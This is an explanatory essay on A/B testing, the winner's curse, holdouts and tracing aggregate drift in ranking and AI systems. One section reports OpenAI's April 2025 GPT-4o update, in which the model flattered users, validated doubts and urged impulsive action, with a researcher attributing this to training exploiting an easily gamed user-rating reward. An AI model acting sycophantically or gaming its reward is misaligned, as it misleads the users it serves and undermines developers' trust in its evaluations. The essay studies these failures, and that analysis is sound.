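A regression that also assumed the effects simply add, but included data from the group with all three changes, was wrong by only 4.9%, which suggests that much of the 30% was chance. Ye and colleagues also plot 1,254 subgroups of users, many of which depart widely from the sum, but the typical chance error in groups that small would be about 35 times as large as in the full sample. The study doesn't show that the changes interacted, but it shows that an experiment with two million users and three major changes can fail to rule out interactions as large as the effects themselves.

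Hosseini reports a clearer case from LinkedIn, involving a page that sold subscriptions. A redesign raised the measured sign-up rate by 26% in its own test, averaged across the texts that another test was showing. For people who saw the old text, the gain was 49%. (The paper transforms the real figures to disguise them.) The redesign therefore helped less alongside some of the new texts, but the best version still combined the redesign with a new text, and the team launched it. People use LinkedIn's tool on tests they already have reason to examine together, so a striking example from it is weak evidence about ordinary pairs of tests.

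Etsy measures the combined effect of all the changes it adopts in a quarter by giving them together to half of an 8% holdout. This effect generally differs from the sum of the separate effects. Interactions are one possible reason for the gap, but overestimated gains and fading novelty also contribute, and the quarterly test doesn't separate these causes.

### Test groups that share training data

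Comparing four groups of users can't reveal every way changes affect each other, because the prediction models in a ranking system keep learning from what users do, and the test and control groups usually contribute to the same training data.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video platform that ranks by predicted completion and predicted viewing time. A test raises the weight on viewing time, so the test group sees more long videos. Their behaviour enters the common training data, the models' predictions change, and both groups get different recommendations as a result. The test then measures

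M(new weights, mixed data) − M(old weights, mixed data)

whereas the effect of launching is

M(new weights, data from new weights) − M(old weights, data from old weights)

The difference can be large enough to turn a measured gain into a loss. Suppose the new weights add 0.10 minutes directly, but every percentage point of training data that comes from them makes the predictions slightly worse, which reduces the time for all users by 0.002 minutes. That loss is the same in both groups, so the test shows +0.10 no matter how long it runs or how many users it covers. After the launch, all the data come from the new weights, and the total effect is 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10.

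Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They point out that it is often lopsided. An algorithm that shows people unfamiliar items generates useful information about those items, and a more cautious competing algorithm can benefit from that information without taking the risk.

Their evidence comes from a test that assigned whole countries to one of two versions of a large recommendation system. The new version boosted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old version, those whose viewing had previously overlapped more with the countries that got the new one engaged more with the boosted content. This fits the theory that the old algorithm was learning from the data of countries using the new version. The evidence isn't conclusive, since countries with similar viewing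 may be alike in other ways, including how they respond to new content.

A platform can train a separate model on each group's data, but each model then has less to learn from, which usually hurts the smaller group more. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to the same version avoids this if the clusters have little influence on one another. Si proposes training each model on the common data but giving more weight to records that the model's version would have been likely to produce. These methods reduced the bias in simulations. More recently, Sigerson and colleagues noted that separating the data can itself make a test differ from the eventual launch, and listed interactions between successive refinements of a feature as an open research question.

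When a platform runs hundreds of tests at once, the shared training data reflect all of them, including the ones that fail. A rejected change can therefore keep affecting the models for as long as they learn from data collected in its test. The effect is probably small, since a typical test group contains 2.5% of users, but no launch review covers it.

Creators' habits also carry the effects of launches from one test to the next. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of a social media company recalls an internal report that claimed to prove ranking was good for users. The company had turned ranking off for a small group of users for a few weeks, and that group used the platform less. But creators had spent years posting for a ranked feed, where flooding the platform with mediocre posts doesn't hurt them because the algorithm buries the failures. The group without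 ranking saw all of those posts. Because ranking had already shaped what creators posted, the experiment couldn't show whether people would have been worse off if the platform had never had it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of changes that passed separately and failed in combination is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was conspicuously sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that this was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

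OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind in a year. For each one, staff often tested many small adjustments to the training process independently, combined them into a single model, and evaluated that model for launch. In part of the training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the process makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape the model's behavior, much as the weights in a value function shape a feed.

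The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for launch measured it. OpenAI followed the positive results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

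In its "early assessment", OpenAI said each change had looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory also increased sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

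A small example shows how harmless changes could add up to this. Suppose the reward for an answer is its score on the main signal plus w times its score for user approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. Training favours the flattering answer once w exceeds 0.25. If w starts at zero and two changes each add 0.15, either change alone leaves training favouring the honest answer, but together they raise w to 0.30 and training favours the flattering one.

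OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the changes interacted, because it gives no measurements of sycophancy for each change alone. Each could have made the model a little more sycophantic without anyone noticing, since nobody was measuring sycophancy. Failing to detect interactions also can't be the whole explanation, because the company did test the combined model on users, and that test included any effect of the changes on one another. The clearest failure was that the company measured ratings, preferences and usage, which sycophancy may well improve, and not sycophancy itself.

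In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, published two days after OpenAI's account, Lambert (2025) puts more of the blame on one change. Lambert, an AI researcher outside the company, infers that OpenAI had trained a model to predict users' ratings and that this reward was too easy to exploit. Lambert thinks that when training involves several rewards, it concentrates on whichever is easiest to raise. The essay also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. If Lambert is right, the update is mainly an example of Goodhart's law, and the other changes may have mattered little. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish results for versions with and without each change.

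Lambert argues that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering by mistake, but also reports that a surprising number of well-regarded people in AI thought the company had done it on purpose and withdrew the update only because of the reaction. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already ruled out sycophancy, and people who do this work at several AI companies told Lambert that keeping users engaged was not among their concerns. They would have had reason to say this even if it were untrue, but the testers' vague unease is also more consistent with a mistake than with a plan.

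OpenAI's update doesn't count as aggregate drift, because the company reviewed all the changes as one model and chose to launch it. Because the changes shipped in a single release, the company could also restore the earlier version within about a day, without first working out which of them had caused the problem.

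## Measuring the total effect of many launches

OpenAI released its changes as one model, so a single test could measure their combined effect. A platform that launches 200 ranking changes in a year has no such test unless it plans one. The easiest substitute is to add up the gains measured in the separate tests, but the sum is usually too high. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Kessler, 2024), a paper from Amazon, says that many companies use such sums to measure each product group's achievements and to divide resources among the groups.

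### Why reported gains add up to too much

Launched changes tend to look better than they are, because favourable chance error helped them pass. This is known as the winner's curse. In the earlier example of a company that ran 2,400 tests, each estimate had a standard error of 0.05%, and a change launched if its estimated effect on time spent was above 0.098%. Luck then plays a different part for changes of different strength:

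| True effect | Chance of launching | Average estimate if it launches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.117% |
| 0.05% | 17% | 0.125% |
| 0.10% | 52% | 0.139% |
| 0.20% | 98% | 0.203% |

Among changes that launch, one with no effect and one that truly adds 0.10% have similar measured gains. A weaker change needs more luck to pass, so its measured gain overstates its true effect by more.

The average exaggeration across all launches follows from two variances. Write σ² for the variance of the true effects across proposals and s² for the variance of the chance errors, and suppose that both follow normal distributions and the average proposal has no effect. An estimate is a true effect plus an independent error, so the estimates have variance σ² + s², and their covariance with the true effects is σ². The line that best predicts the true effect from the estimate has a slope equal to the covariance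 divided by the variance:

expected true effect = estimate × σ² / (σ² + s²)

This holds at every value of the estimate, so it also holds on average for any group of changes that a company picks by their estimates:

average estimate among launches / average true effect among launches = (σ² + s²) / σ²

In the example both spreads are 0.05%, so the factor is 2. The reported gains add up to 26%, and the true total is 13%.

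The launch threshold doesn't affect the factor, because a stricter threshold raises the average estimate and the average true effect in the same proportion. Four times as many users per test would cut the factor to 1.25, while a quarter as many would raise it to 5. The factor also depends on the quality of the proposals. If the average proposal lowered time spent by 0.02%, a change with an estimated effect of 0.13% would have an expected true effect of 0.055%, so the estimate would be 2.4 times the expected true effect.

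The usual confidence interval does not reveal this bias. The standard error of the sum is √199 × 0.05%, or 0.7%, so an analyst who ignored the selection would report a total gain between 24.5% and 27.3%. Chou and colleagues point out that the bias shrinks with the number of users in each test, not with the number of tests, so adding more tests of the same size makes the estimate more precise but no less biased.

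Under the same assumptions, the company's estimate of the total effect is wrong by half, but nearly every launch did improve on its predecessor. Only about 4% of the launches, or 8 out of 199, truly lowered time spent, though that share would be higher if real proposals were mostly harmful.

The sum can be even more misleading for a metric that the company didn't select on. In the earlier version of the example with correlated errors, the reported effects on quality add up to a gain of about 1.3%, while quality actually falls by 5.2%.

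### Correcting the sum

In 2018, Minyong Lee and Milan Shen of Airbnb published a correction for the total effect of a set of launches. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, describes the problem they addressed as unconditional bias, meaning the excess to expect before anyone knows which tests will pass. Every test has some chance of passing with an inflated result. A test with true effect Δ, standard error s and launch threshold k adds an average excess of

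s × φ((k − Δ) / s)

to the company's sum, where φ is the height of the normal curve. The analyst adds this up over all the tests, including the failures, and subtracts it from the reported total. Since nobody knows Δ, the measured estimate takes its place. This makes it a plug-in estimator, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, note that Lee and Shen combined it with bootstrapping, which gauges uncertainty by redrawing the data many times.

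In the 2,400-test example, the correction removes about 14.6 points from the reported 25.9%, leaving 11.3%. This is much closer to the true 13% than the original sum. It is slightly low because the estimates are more spread out than the true effects, which puts too many of them near the threshold, where the formula subtracts the most.

Kessler's correction is Bayesian and works on each change separately. It starts from an assumption about how the true effects of proposals are distributed, with a mean μ and a variance σ² that the company estimates from past tests. It then moves each estimate towards the mean:

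expected true effect = w × estimate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = σ² / (σ² + s²)

With μ at zero, this is the line derived above. If the assumed distribution is right, the company doesn't need to adjust for having picked the winners, since the prediction is already correct on average at each value of the estimate. Mudd and colleagues describe an exception in which a company tests the same change several times and counts only the tests that the change passed. The company then has to model that selection too.

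Kessler applied the method to Amazon's 2023 tests, using one engagement metric and assuming for simplicity that every team followed the same launch rule. The corrected total was 41% of the reported sum. One product group's reported gains were about two and a half times another's, but its corrected gains were seven times as large. Allocating budgets according to the reported gains would therefore have rewarded noisy tests.

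No holdout confirmed the Amazon figure, so it depends on the assumed distribution of true effects. In simulations based on Amazon's tests, the Bayesian total was less biased than the simple sum unless the company understated the variance of those effects by more than a factor of four.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta ran a better check, using 167 experiments that the company had repeated on new users. They compared each corrected estimate with the second result. A uniform correction like Kessler's reduced the average gap by 12%, while their own version, which corrects large estimates less, reduced it by 21%. The uniform correction shrank large estimates too much, because real effects include more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. With the figures from the example, the uniform correction would lower an estimate of 0.50% to 0.25%, whereas the newer method would lower it only to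 0.48%. The repeat experiments were noisy too, so neither correction could have closed the gap completely.

These methods remove exaggeration due to chance. But they still add up effects measured separately for each launch, so the corrected sum can be wrong if launches interact or their effects fade.

### Judging a whole launch rule

Chou and colleagues use the same concern about totals to choose between launch rules. They judge a rule by its cumulative return, which is the total effect on the company's main outcome if the rule had decided every past experiment. To keep the winner's curse out of the answer, they never use the same people to pick a winner and to measure it:

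1. Divide the users in each past experiment at random into, say, ten parts.
2. Apply the rule to nine of the parts and note which version it would launch.
3. Measure that version's effect on the main outcome in the tenth part.
4. Repeat until each part has served as the tenth, then average the results and add them up across experiments.

The result is slightly pessimistic, because the rule has less data to work with than it would in practice.

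In their 123 Netflix tests, the choice of estimate changed how two candidate launch rules compared. One rule was to launch the version with the largest significant gain on a new metric. The other also allowed a launch if only the old metric was significant. The more permissive rule looked far better in simple sums, but the two looked about equally good in the split-sample estimates. Even the 33% improvement over the existing rule had a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09, just short of conventional significance, though the new rule was easy to adopt.

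A company could look for drift by applying this method to content quality instead of the main outcome. In the running example, the estimated total effect on quality would have a standard error of roughly 0.7%, so a fall of 5.2% would be obvious. If quality were measured by a survey that one user in a hundred answered, the standard error would be about 7%, too large to detect the fall. The method also assumes that the effect of one launch doesn't depend on the others, and it includes only effects that appeared during the original tests.

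### How a holdout works

A holdout, a group of users who don't receive the launches, measures the total effect directly. The company picks the group before the first launch of the period and compares it with everyone else at the end, on any metrics it chooses. Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* gives a typical size of 1% to 5% of users and a duration of weeks or months. Coleman (2021) reports in *Introducing Holdouts*, an article from the testing company Statsig, that every team at Facebook measured its combined effect over six months against a holdout of that size. Datadog, which also sells testing software, warns that a holdout usually can't measure past experiments that ran without one.

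Comparing the holdout with other users at the end of the period does not isolate the effect of the launches, because those users were also exposed to the period's failed tests. Datadog describes one solution, which is to compare the holdout with a separate group that received only the winning versions.

Etsy solves the problem by randomly splitting its holdout group in two at the end of each quarter. One half gets every adopted change at once, and the other stays on the old version for several more weeks. Both halves have had the same experience before the split, but nobody in the comparison has used the new version for long.

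A holdout is much better than ordinary tests at detecting a loss that builds up slowly. Suppose the platform in the running example has 100 million users and holds back 1% of them for the whole year. If users vary as much as before, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.084%. The table gives the true effects in standard errors.

| Metric | Average launch, in its own test | All 200 launches, in the holdout |
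|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 1.3 | 155 |
| Content quality | −0.5 | −62 |
| Content quality, from a survey of 1 in 100 users | −0.05 | −6 |

The survey is too noisy to judge a single launch but adequate for judging a year's launches together. A platform can therefore use such a metric in a holdout even if it rejects it for launch decisions.

Etsy nevertheless finds its results quite noisy. Its teams often adopt changes with little or no measured effect because design reviews or user research support them, or because later improvements will build on them. Teams also pursue different metrics, and a change that affects one part of the site barely moves a sitewide average. The company could run a separate holdout for each page, but the separate results would not give it an overall answer.

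Users in a holdout go without improvements. If a year's launches add 13% to time spent, a 1% holdout reduces total time spent by 0.13% as of December, and by about half that on average over the year. This loss is modest, roughly equal to what one average launch adds.

The engineering is more of a burden because teams have to keep the old code working beside the new. For a ranking system, that can mean running last January's prediction models for a small fraction of users. Spotify warns that the holdout is contaminated if a single team forgets to exclude it. Etsy has to fit its comparisons around the period when it freezes its code for peak shopping. It also exempts some changes because it can't maintain both versions for a quarter, so the measured total leaves those changes out.

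Replacing the holdout every six months also brings back the moving baseline, though over longer intervals. One holdout compares June's system with January's, and the next compares December's with July's. Adding these results is safer than adding the results of individual experiments, because the company hasn't selected them for being favourable and each includes the interactions among that half-year's launches. But if quality falls by 1% every half-year, each report may look tolerable even though the loss over five years is nearly 10%.

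### What Airbnb found

Airbnb compared the sum of its test results with a holdout estimate. According to a second-hand account from GrowthBook, a company that sells testing software and recommends holdouts, the simple sum was 2 times the holdout estimate, and the corrected sum was still 1.3 times the estimate.

If these figures are right, the winner's curse explained about 0.7 of the excess of 1.0. GrowthBook suggests two possible causes for the remaining 0.3, diminishing returns over time and features that take users from one another. Chance error in the holdout could also account for some of the remainder. The correction seems unlikely to have been too small, at least if Airbnb's tests resembled the running example, where it is slightly too large.

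The correction reduced Airbnb's total by about a third and Amazon's by nearly 60%. The halving in the example falls between these, so its noise assumptions are at least realistic. None of these figures comes from a social media feed, and Airbnb's result doesn't cover metrics that its teams weren't trying to raise.

### Experiments without ranking

Several platforms have gone further and compared their current ranking with almost no ranking at all. Cunningham and colleagues collected three results:

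- In a 2018 test, Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed. Their time on the site was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.
- In a study around the 2020 US election, three months of a similar feed reduced time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.
- Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed in 2016. A 2022 paper reported that they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

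In *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, an article about leaked documents, Kantrowitz (2021) writes that Facebook's attempt "didn't go well". The difference between 3% after ten days and 20% over three months fits an effect that grows slowly, but Facebook's ranking may simply have become more engaging through launches in the two years between the tests.

These experiments are good evidence that ranking makes people use a platform more, but weak evidence about drift, because they compare the latest system with no ranking rather than with an earlier system. Suppose good posts make up 50% of viewing in a chronological feed, 60% under January's ranking and 57% under December's. A test in December would show that ranking raises that share by 7 percentage points. The company could truthfully publish that result without revealing the 3-point loss since January.

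A platform could learn more from such a group by repeating the comparison. In this example, the advantage of ranking would shrink from 10 points to 7, revealing the decline. That only works if the chronological feed itself stays the same, and it probably won't if creators write for the ranked feed that most people see. Unranked groups also usually keep some quality filters and variety rules, so their feeds aren't purely chronological.

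Even an ideal comparison with January would show only how the metrics had changed. To learn whether the system had drifted from what the company intended, someone would have to state that intention in a form they could check with a metric or a survey.

### What a holdout misses

A holdout can't measure an outcome that nobody records. But because the old system is still running, the company can add new measurements later, which it can't do with an archive of old tests. If the company starts to worry in November that the feed has become angrier, it can survey both groups then. It can also compare how many likes a reply is worth under the January and December systems, which would measure drift directly even if no engagement metric had moved. Neither comparison is possible once the company ends the holdout and deletes the old code.

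Some effects of launches reach holdout users through other people. Spotify gives the example of a friend whose new feature changes what a holdout user sees. Suppose a year's launches raise commenting by 15%, with 10 points coming from changes to each user's own feed and 5 from seeing friends comment more. If 1% of users are in the holdout, nearly all their friends have the new system, so holdout users get almost all of the 5-point effect. With a baseline of 100, the company then compares 115 with about 105 and finds a rise of about 9.5% instead of 15%. If the extra comments are hostile, the holdout understates the harm in the same way.

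Creators are a more serious problem for the same reason. If the launches have encouraged creators to provoke people, both groups get more provocative posts, and the comparison measures only the difference in how the two systems rank those posts. A larger holdout would hardly help unless it covered whole communities, including their creators.

Freezing January's prediction models tends to exaggerate the benefit of the launches, because the models gradually fall behind on new topics and new users, while December's system stays up to date. If the company instead retrains them on the holdout's own data, there may be too little of it, which also tends to exaggerate the benefit. Retraining them on shared data, nearly all of which comes from the new ranking, can either exaggerate or understate the benefit.

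Finally, the difference between the two systems keeps changing during the comparison. Sigerson and colleagues call this an evolving treatment, and list how to infer the long-term effect of the finished version as an open problem. When the company compares the groups, January's launches have had months to take effect, but the latest ones have had only days. If effects on daily users take a month to reach half their final size, and launches arrive evenly over six months, the comparison on the last day shows about 76% of the eventual total. Keeping the holdout for three more months, with any later launches going to both groups, would raise that to about 97%. A method like Etsy's, which introduces everything at once, would show about 48% after four weeks. For effects as slow as those of Pandora's ads, three extra months would still be too short.

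## Tracing an outcome to a single launch

A holdout can show that a year of launches lowered content quality by 5%, but not which launches did it. Tracing one user's decision to quit is harder still. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan describes a user who enjoys an app, realizes over six months that it has brought them no lasting benefit, and quits. Without an A/B test, Narayanan writes, there is no good way to tell which of the platform's countless changes in that time were responsible, and a six-month test is usually too slow to run.

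People who ask why a user left may want to know which launch caused it, how much each launch contributed, or who is responsible. These questions can have different answers. For example, undoing one launch might bring back everyone who left, even though that launch did no harm until two others shipped and its engineers couldn't have foreseen those two.

Even a perfect experiment can't show what caused one user's outcome. Suppose a holdout shows that the launches raised the share of users who quit within six months from 5.0% to 5.5%. If the launches persuaded nobody to stay, one in 11 of the users who quit would have stayed without the launches. The data can't identify these users, because the platform can't observe the same person both with and without the launches.

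### Dividing a loss among three launches

Even for the average user, the loss may not divide neatly among launches. Suppose a platform launches A, which gives replies more weight, then B, which adds posts from strangers, and then C, which sends a notification for every new reply. Any one or two of these are harmless, but with all three, heated threads reach so many people that a quality score falls by 3 points.

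| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit each launch in order | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove one at a time from the final system | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Add each one alone to the original system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Crediting launches in order means comparing each version with the one before it, as a moving baseline does. The results add up to the true total, and they include the figure C's reviewers need, a loss of 3 points if it launches now. But the blame depends on launch order, so if C had launched first and B last, B would have received all of it.

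Removing one launch at a time is more useful for repairs. Undoing any of the three recovers all 3 points, so the company can give up whichever it values least. The three recoveries add up to 9 points, so they can't be shares of the 3-point loss. Adding each launch alone to the original system shows no loss, which is roughly what three teams would find if they tested their changes at the same time on small groups.

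The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, is the average effect of a launch over every possible order:

Shapley value of launch i = average over all orders of [M(earlier launches + i) − M(earlier launches)]

Here M is the metric, and "earlier" means earlier in the given order. Three launches can be ordered in six ways. Each launch gets the full 3 points in the two orders where it comes last and 0 in the other four, so its average is 1. This is a reasonable way to divide credit or blame between teams, because the shares add up to the total and no team gains by launching first. But it is a poor guide to repairs, because undoing A would recover 3 points, not 1.

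The methods also disagree when launches duplicate each other. Suppose D and E each fill the feed with the same clickbait, and either one alone causes the full 3-point drop. If D launched first, crediting by order attributes all 3 points to D. Removing only one of them recovers nothing, so a company that tested removals one at a time would find no effect from either. The Shapley value attributes 1.5 points to each.

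Even the Shapley value depends on which orders the analyst counts. If B modifies A and could not exist without it, three of the six orders are impossible. In the other three, B comes last twice and C once, so A gets 0, B gets 2 and C gets 1.

In the first example, the underlying facts are the quality scores for the eight possible combinations of A, B and C. Each method summarizes those scores for a different purpose, and no further measurement could show that one summary is the true division.

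### Why the full calculation is out of reach

Each launch can be present or absent, so 20 launches have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing each combination on a million different users would take about a trillion users. For 200 launches, the number of combinations has 61 digits.

An analyst could estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, but 200 orders of 20 launches would still require up to 3,800 versions of the system. It takes less work to give every launch its own switch and turn each switch off at random for half the users in a test. A test with a million users then estimates the effects of all 20 launches at once, each about as precisely as an ordinary million-user test of one launch.

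If launches interact only in pairs, these estimates equal the Shapley values. In the earlier example of the reply weight and the new candidate source, both methods give −0.035 and −0.015 minutes. The methods differ when three launches interact. A, B and C would each get 0.75 instead of their Shapley value of 1, because for each launch, the other two are both switched on for only a quarter of users.

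All of this requires running old versions, which often no longer work. The company may have deleted the data behind an old prediction model, or engineers may have rewritten launch 5's code in launch 12, so that no version ever had 12 without 5. The task is easier if the company only wants to know how the launches changed the order of posts. It can then rank stored posts with each version without involving users, and sorting 20 launches into four groups reduces the number of combinations to 16.

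### How companies look for a cause

The most direct method is a reverse experiment, in which the company reverts a suspected launch for a random group of users and leaves everything else up to date. This measures the effect of removing that launch today, including its interactions with later launches.

Reverse experiments work well when one launch caused most of the decline. In the running example, 200 launches together lower content quality by 5.2%, and the worst of them would typically lower it by about 0.16%. A reverse experiment with the usual standard error of 0.05% would detect that loss about nine times in ten, but undoing the launch would leave 97% of the decline. Even the ten worst launches would account for only about a quarter of it. A reverse experiment on an average launch would almost always fail to detect a loss.

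Switching off a launch may also not undo its effects. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem, called hysteresis, in which removing a cause doesn't return a system to its earlier state. Long-time users of a language app who stop for a week keep nearly all their fluency, so a week's break wouldn't show how much the app had taught them. Similarly, if a launch led creators to write provocative posts, users in a reverse experiment will still see those posts.

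Another method is to search the change log for launches shortly before a metric moved. Meta has automated much of this for its servers. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that monitors about 800,000 series of measurements, such as processor use, and detects declines in performance as small as 0.005%. *DrP* (2025) describes another Meta tool, which ranks thousands of code and configuration changes by how likely they are to have caused an incident.

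To search the launch log for a cause, an analyst needs to know roughly when the drop happened. At Google Search's 2023 rate of 13 launches a day, dating a drop to within a week leaves about 90 candidate launches. Aggregate drift may have no distinct drop to date, because 200 small losses spread over a year look like a steady decline. When a launch's effect takes months to develop, the analyst can also end up examining the wrong launches.

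Analysts can narrow the list of possible launches by breaking the metric down by country, device or type of post. If a decline affects only Android phones, they can set aside launches that changed only the iPhone app. These breakdowns help much less with a ranking weight that applies to every feed.

### How well the search works

Finding the cause is slow even when something has clearly broken. Kohavi et al. (2012) found that each of the puzzling experiment results they investigated took several people weeks or months to explain. Atlassian's *Catching and mitigating performance regressions at scale in Jira Cloud* reports that tracing a slowdown can take days and that many investigations go unsolved. Atlassian's engineers make thousands of changes a day to feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the product on and off.

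Automated tools for finding causes get mixed results. The method in *NetCause* (2026) ranked a correct cause first in 35.5% of incidents on large computer networks. A tool for mobile apps in *Scaling Mobile Chaos Testing with AI-Driven Test Execution* (2026) was right 50% of the time with its first suggestion and 88% of the time with its top five. The mobile tool is accurate enough to be useful because checking several suggestions takes about ten minutes, while engineers had been spending about three hours on the search.

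Performance can also drop sharply when the data change. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) tested a diagnostic method called BARO on two releases of the same benchmark that recorded different kinds of metrics. On one application, BARO's first guess was right in 74% of cases in the first release and 14% in the second, though its top three guesses in the second still included the true cause in 88% of cases. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) tested BARO on real operating data. On one dataset, its top three guesses included the cause in only 12.9% of cases, compared with 14.3% for a control.

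These benchmarks cover broken servers, networks and apps, and drift is probably harder to diagnose. *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails* (2026) points out that such benchmarks assume the cause appears during the period being examined, as a signal above its normal level. The cause of drift may have launched months earlier, and it may never have produced a visible signal of its own.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

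A case at the AI company Anthropic shows how long a diagnosis can take even when there are only three causes. In August and early September 2025, users complained that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults:

- From 5 August, the company's systems sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts.
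- From 25 August, a misconfiguration on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- In late August, a change to the code that picks each next word exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The most likely word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

The routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

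The methods for dividing a loss give different answers here too. If we treat the two figures as before and after the routine change, and assume that change would have been harmless without the fault, crediting by order assigns 0.8 points to the fault and 15.2 to the change. Fixing the fault recovers all 16 points, and undoing the change recovers 15.2. The Shapley values are 8.4 for the fault and 7.6 for the change. Anthropic fixed the fault, which makes sense because the routine change was useful and would do no harm once the fault was fixed.

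In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related problem, and it happened to hide the deeper compiler fault. They removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the original cause. A search of the change log would correctly find the removal, but the fault existed before then.

Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. It listed two separate problems in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 9 September, and announced there on 12 September that it had identified the root causes. Several things slowed the diagnosis. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict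 one another. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

### Faults and approved changes

With a fault, engineers at least know what the system should have done, so they can write a test that fails until they fix the fault. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), commenter Mike Hearn finds the apparent lack of such tests the most interesting part of the story. Engineers also lose little by removing a fault, because nobody wanted it.

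An approved ranking change usually does what its engineers intended. If a higher reply weight brings in more arguments, there is no bug to fix. The company has to decide whether the extra replies are worth the arguments, and undoing the launch means losing the benefit reviewers approved it for.

Users complained about Claude Code again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to one fault and two changes that worked as designed. The three affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

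The fault repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It had passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and confirming the cause took more than a week.

One of the intended changes lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits. Anthropic knew the effect from its tests, which had shown slightly less intelligent answers in exchange for much less waiting. Users disliked the trade, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month.

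The other was an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, staff tested the effect of each line in the model's instructions by removing it and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this instruction in place. Anthropic withdrew it four days after its release. Removing one line at a time worked here because the lines were easy to delete and the effect was large.

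OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of Codex, its programming tool, came closer to what a search for drift might look like. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team believed that gradual shifts in behaviour had combined with smaller issues, such as slightly worse results on older hardware and a fault that made Codex switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

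The team reviewed over 100 code changes, compared many versions of the tool, and fitted models that related users' return rates to hardware, software version and time of day. It also removed more than 60 feature flags to simplify the system. Removing them together may have been good engineering, but it makes it harder to learn which ones mattered. The investigation doesn't establish that Codex had got worse overall, either. The company's main metrics had shown no immediate sign of a decline, and users' setups had become more complicated, which can also produce worse results.

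### Who is responsible for the total

When many small launches cause a decline, it can seem that nobody is to blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. When many people contribute to a result, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed and whether they had an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion, rather than blame whoever is at the top or the whole group.

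By that standard, the reviewers of ordinary launches have a good excuse. They saw fair evidence for each change, and the average loss was too small for their tests to detect. Nobody showed them the total or asked them to approve it. The Shapley value doesn't change this, because equal shares of the loss don't imply equal blame. In the example with A, B and C, the reviewers of C could have tested it alongside the other two, but the reviewers of A couldn't have known what would follow.

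The excuse is weaker for whoever chose the launch rule and the metrics. They knew that reviewers would apply the rule hundreds of times, and the combined effect of many launches can be predictable even when the effect of each one isn't. In the running example, the company could have learned from 2,400 past tests that launches chosen for time spent tend to lower quality. Similarly, a manager who pays sales staff only by volume can't plausibly claim to be surprised by pushy selling, even if the manager didn't approve any particular sale.

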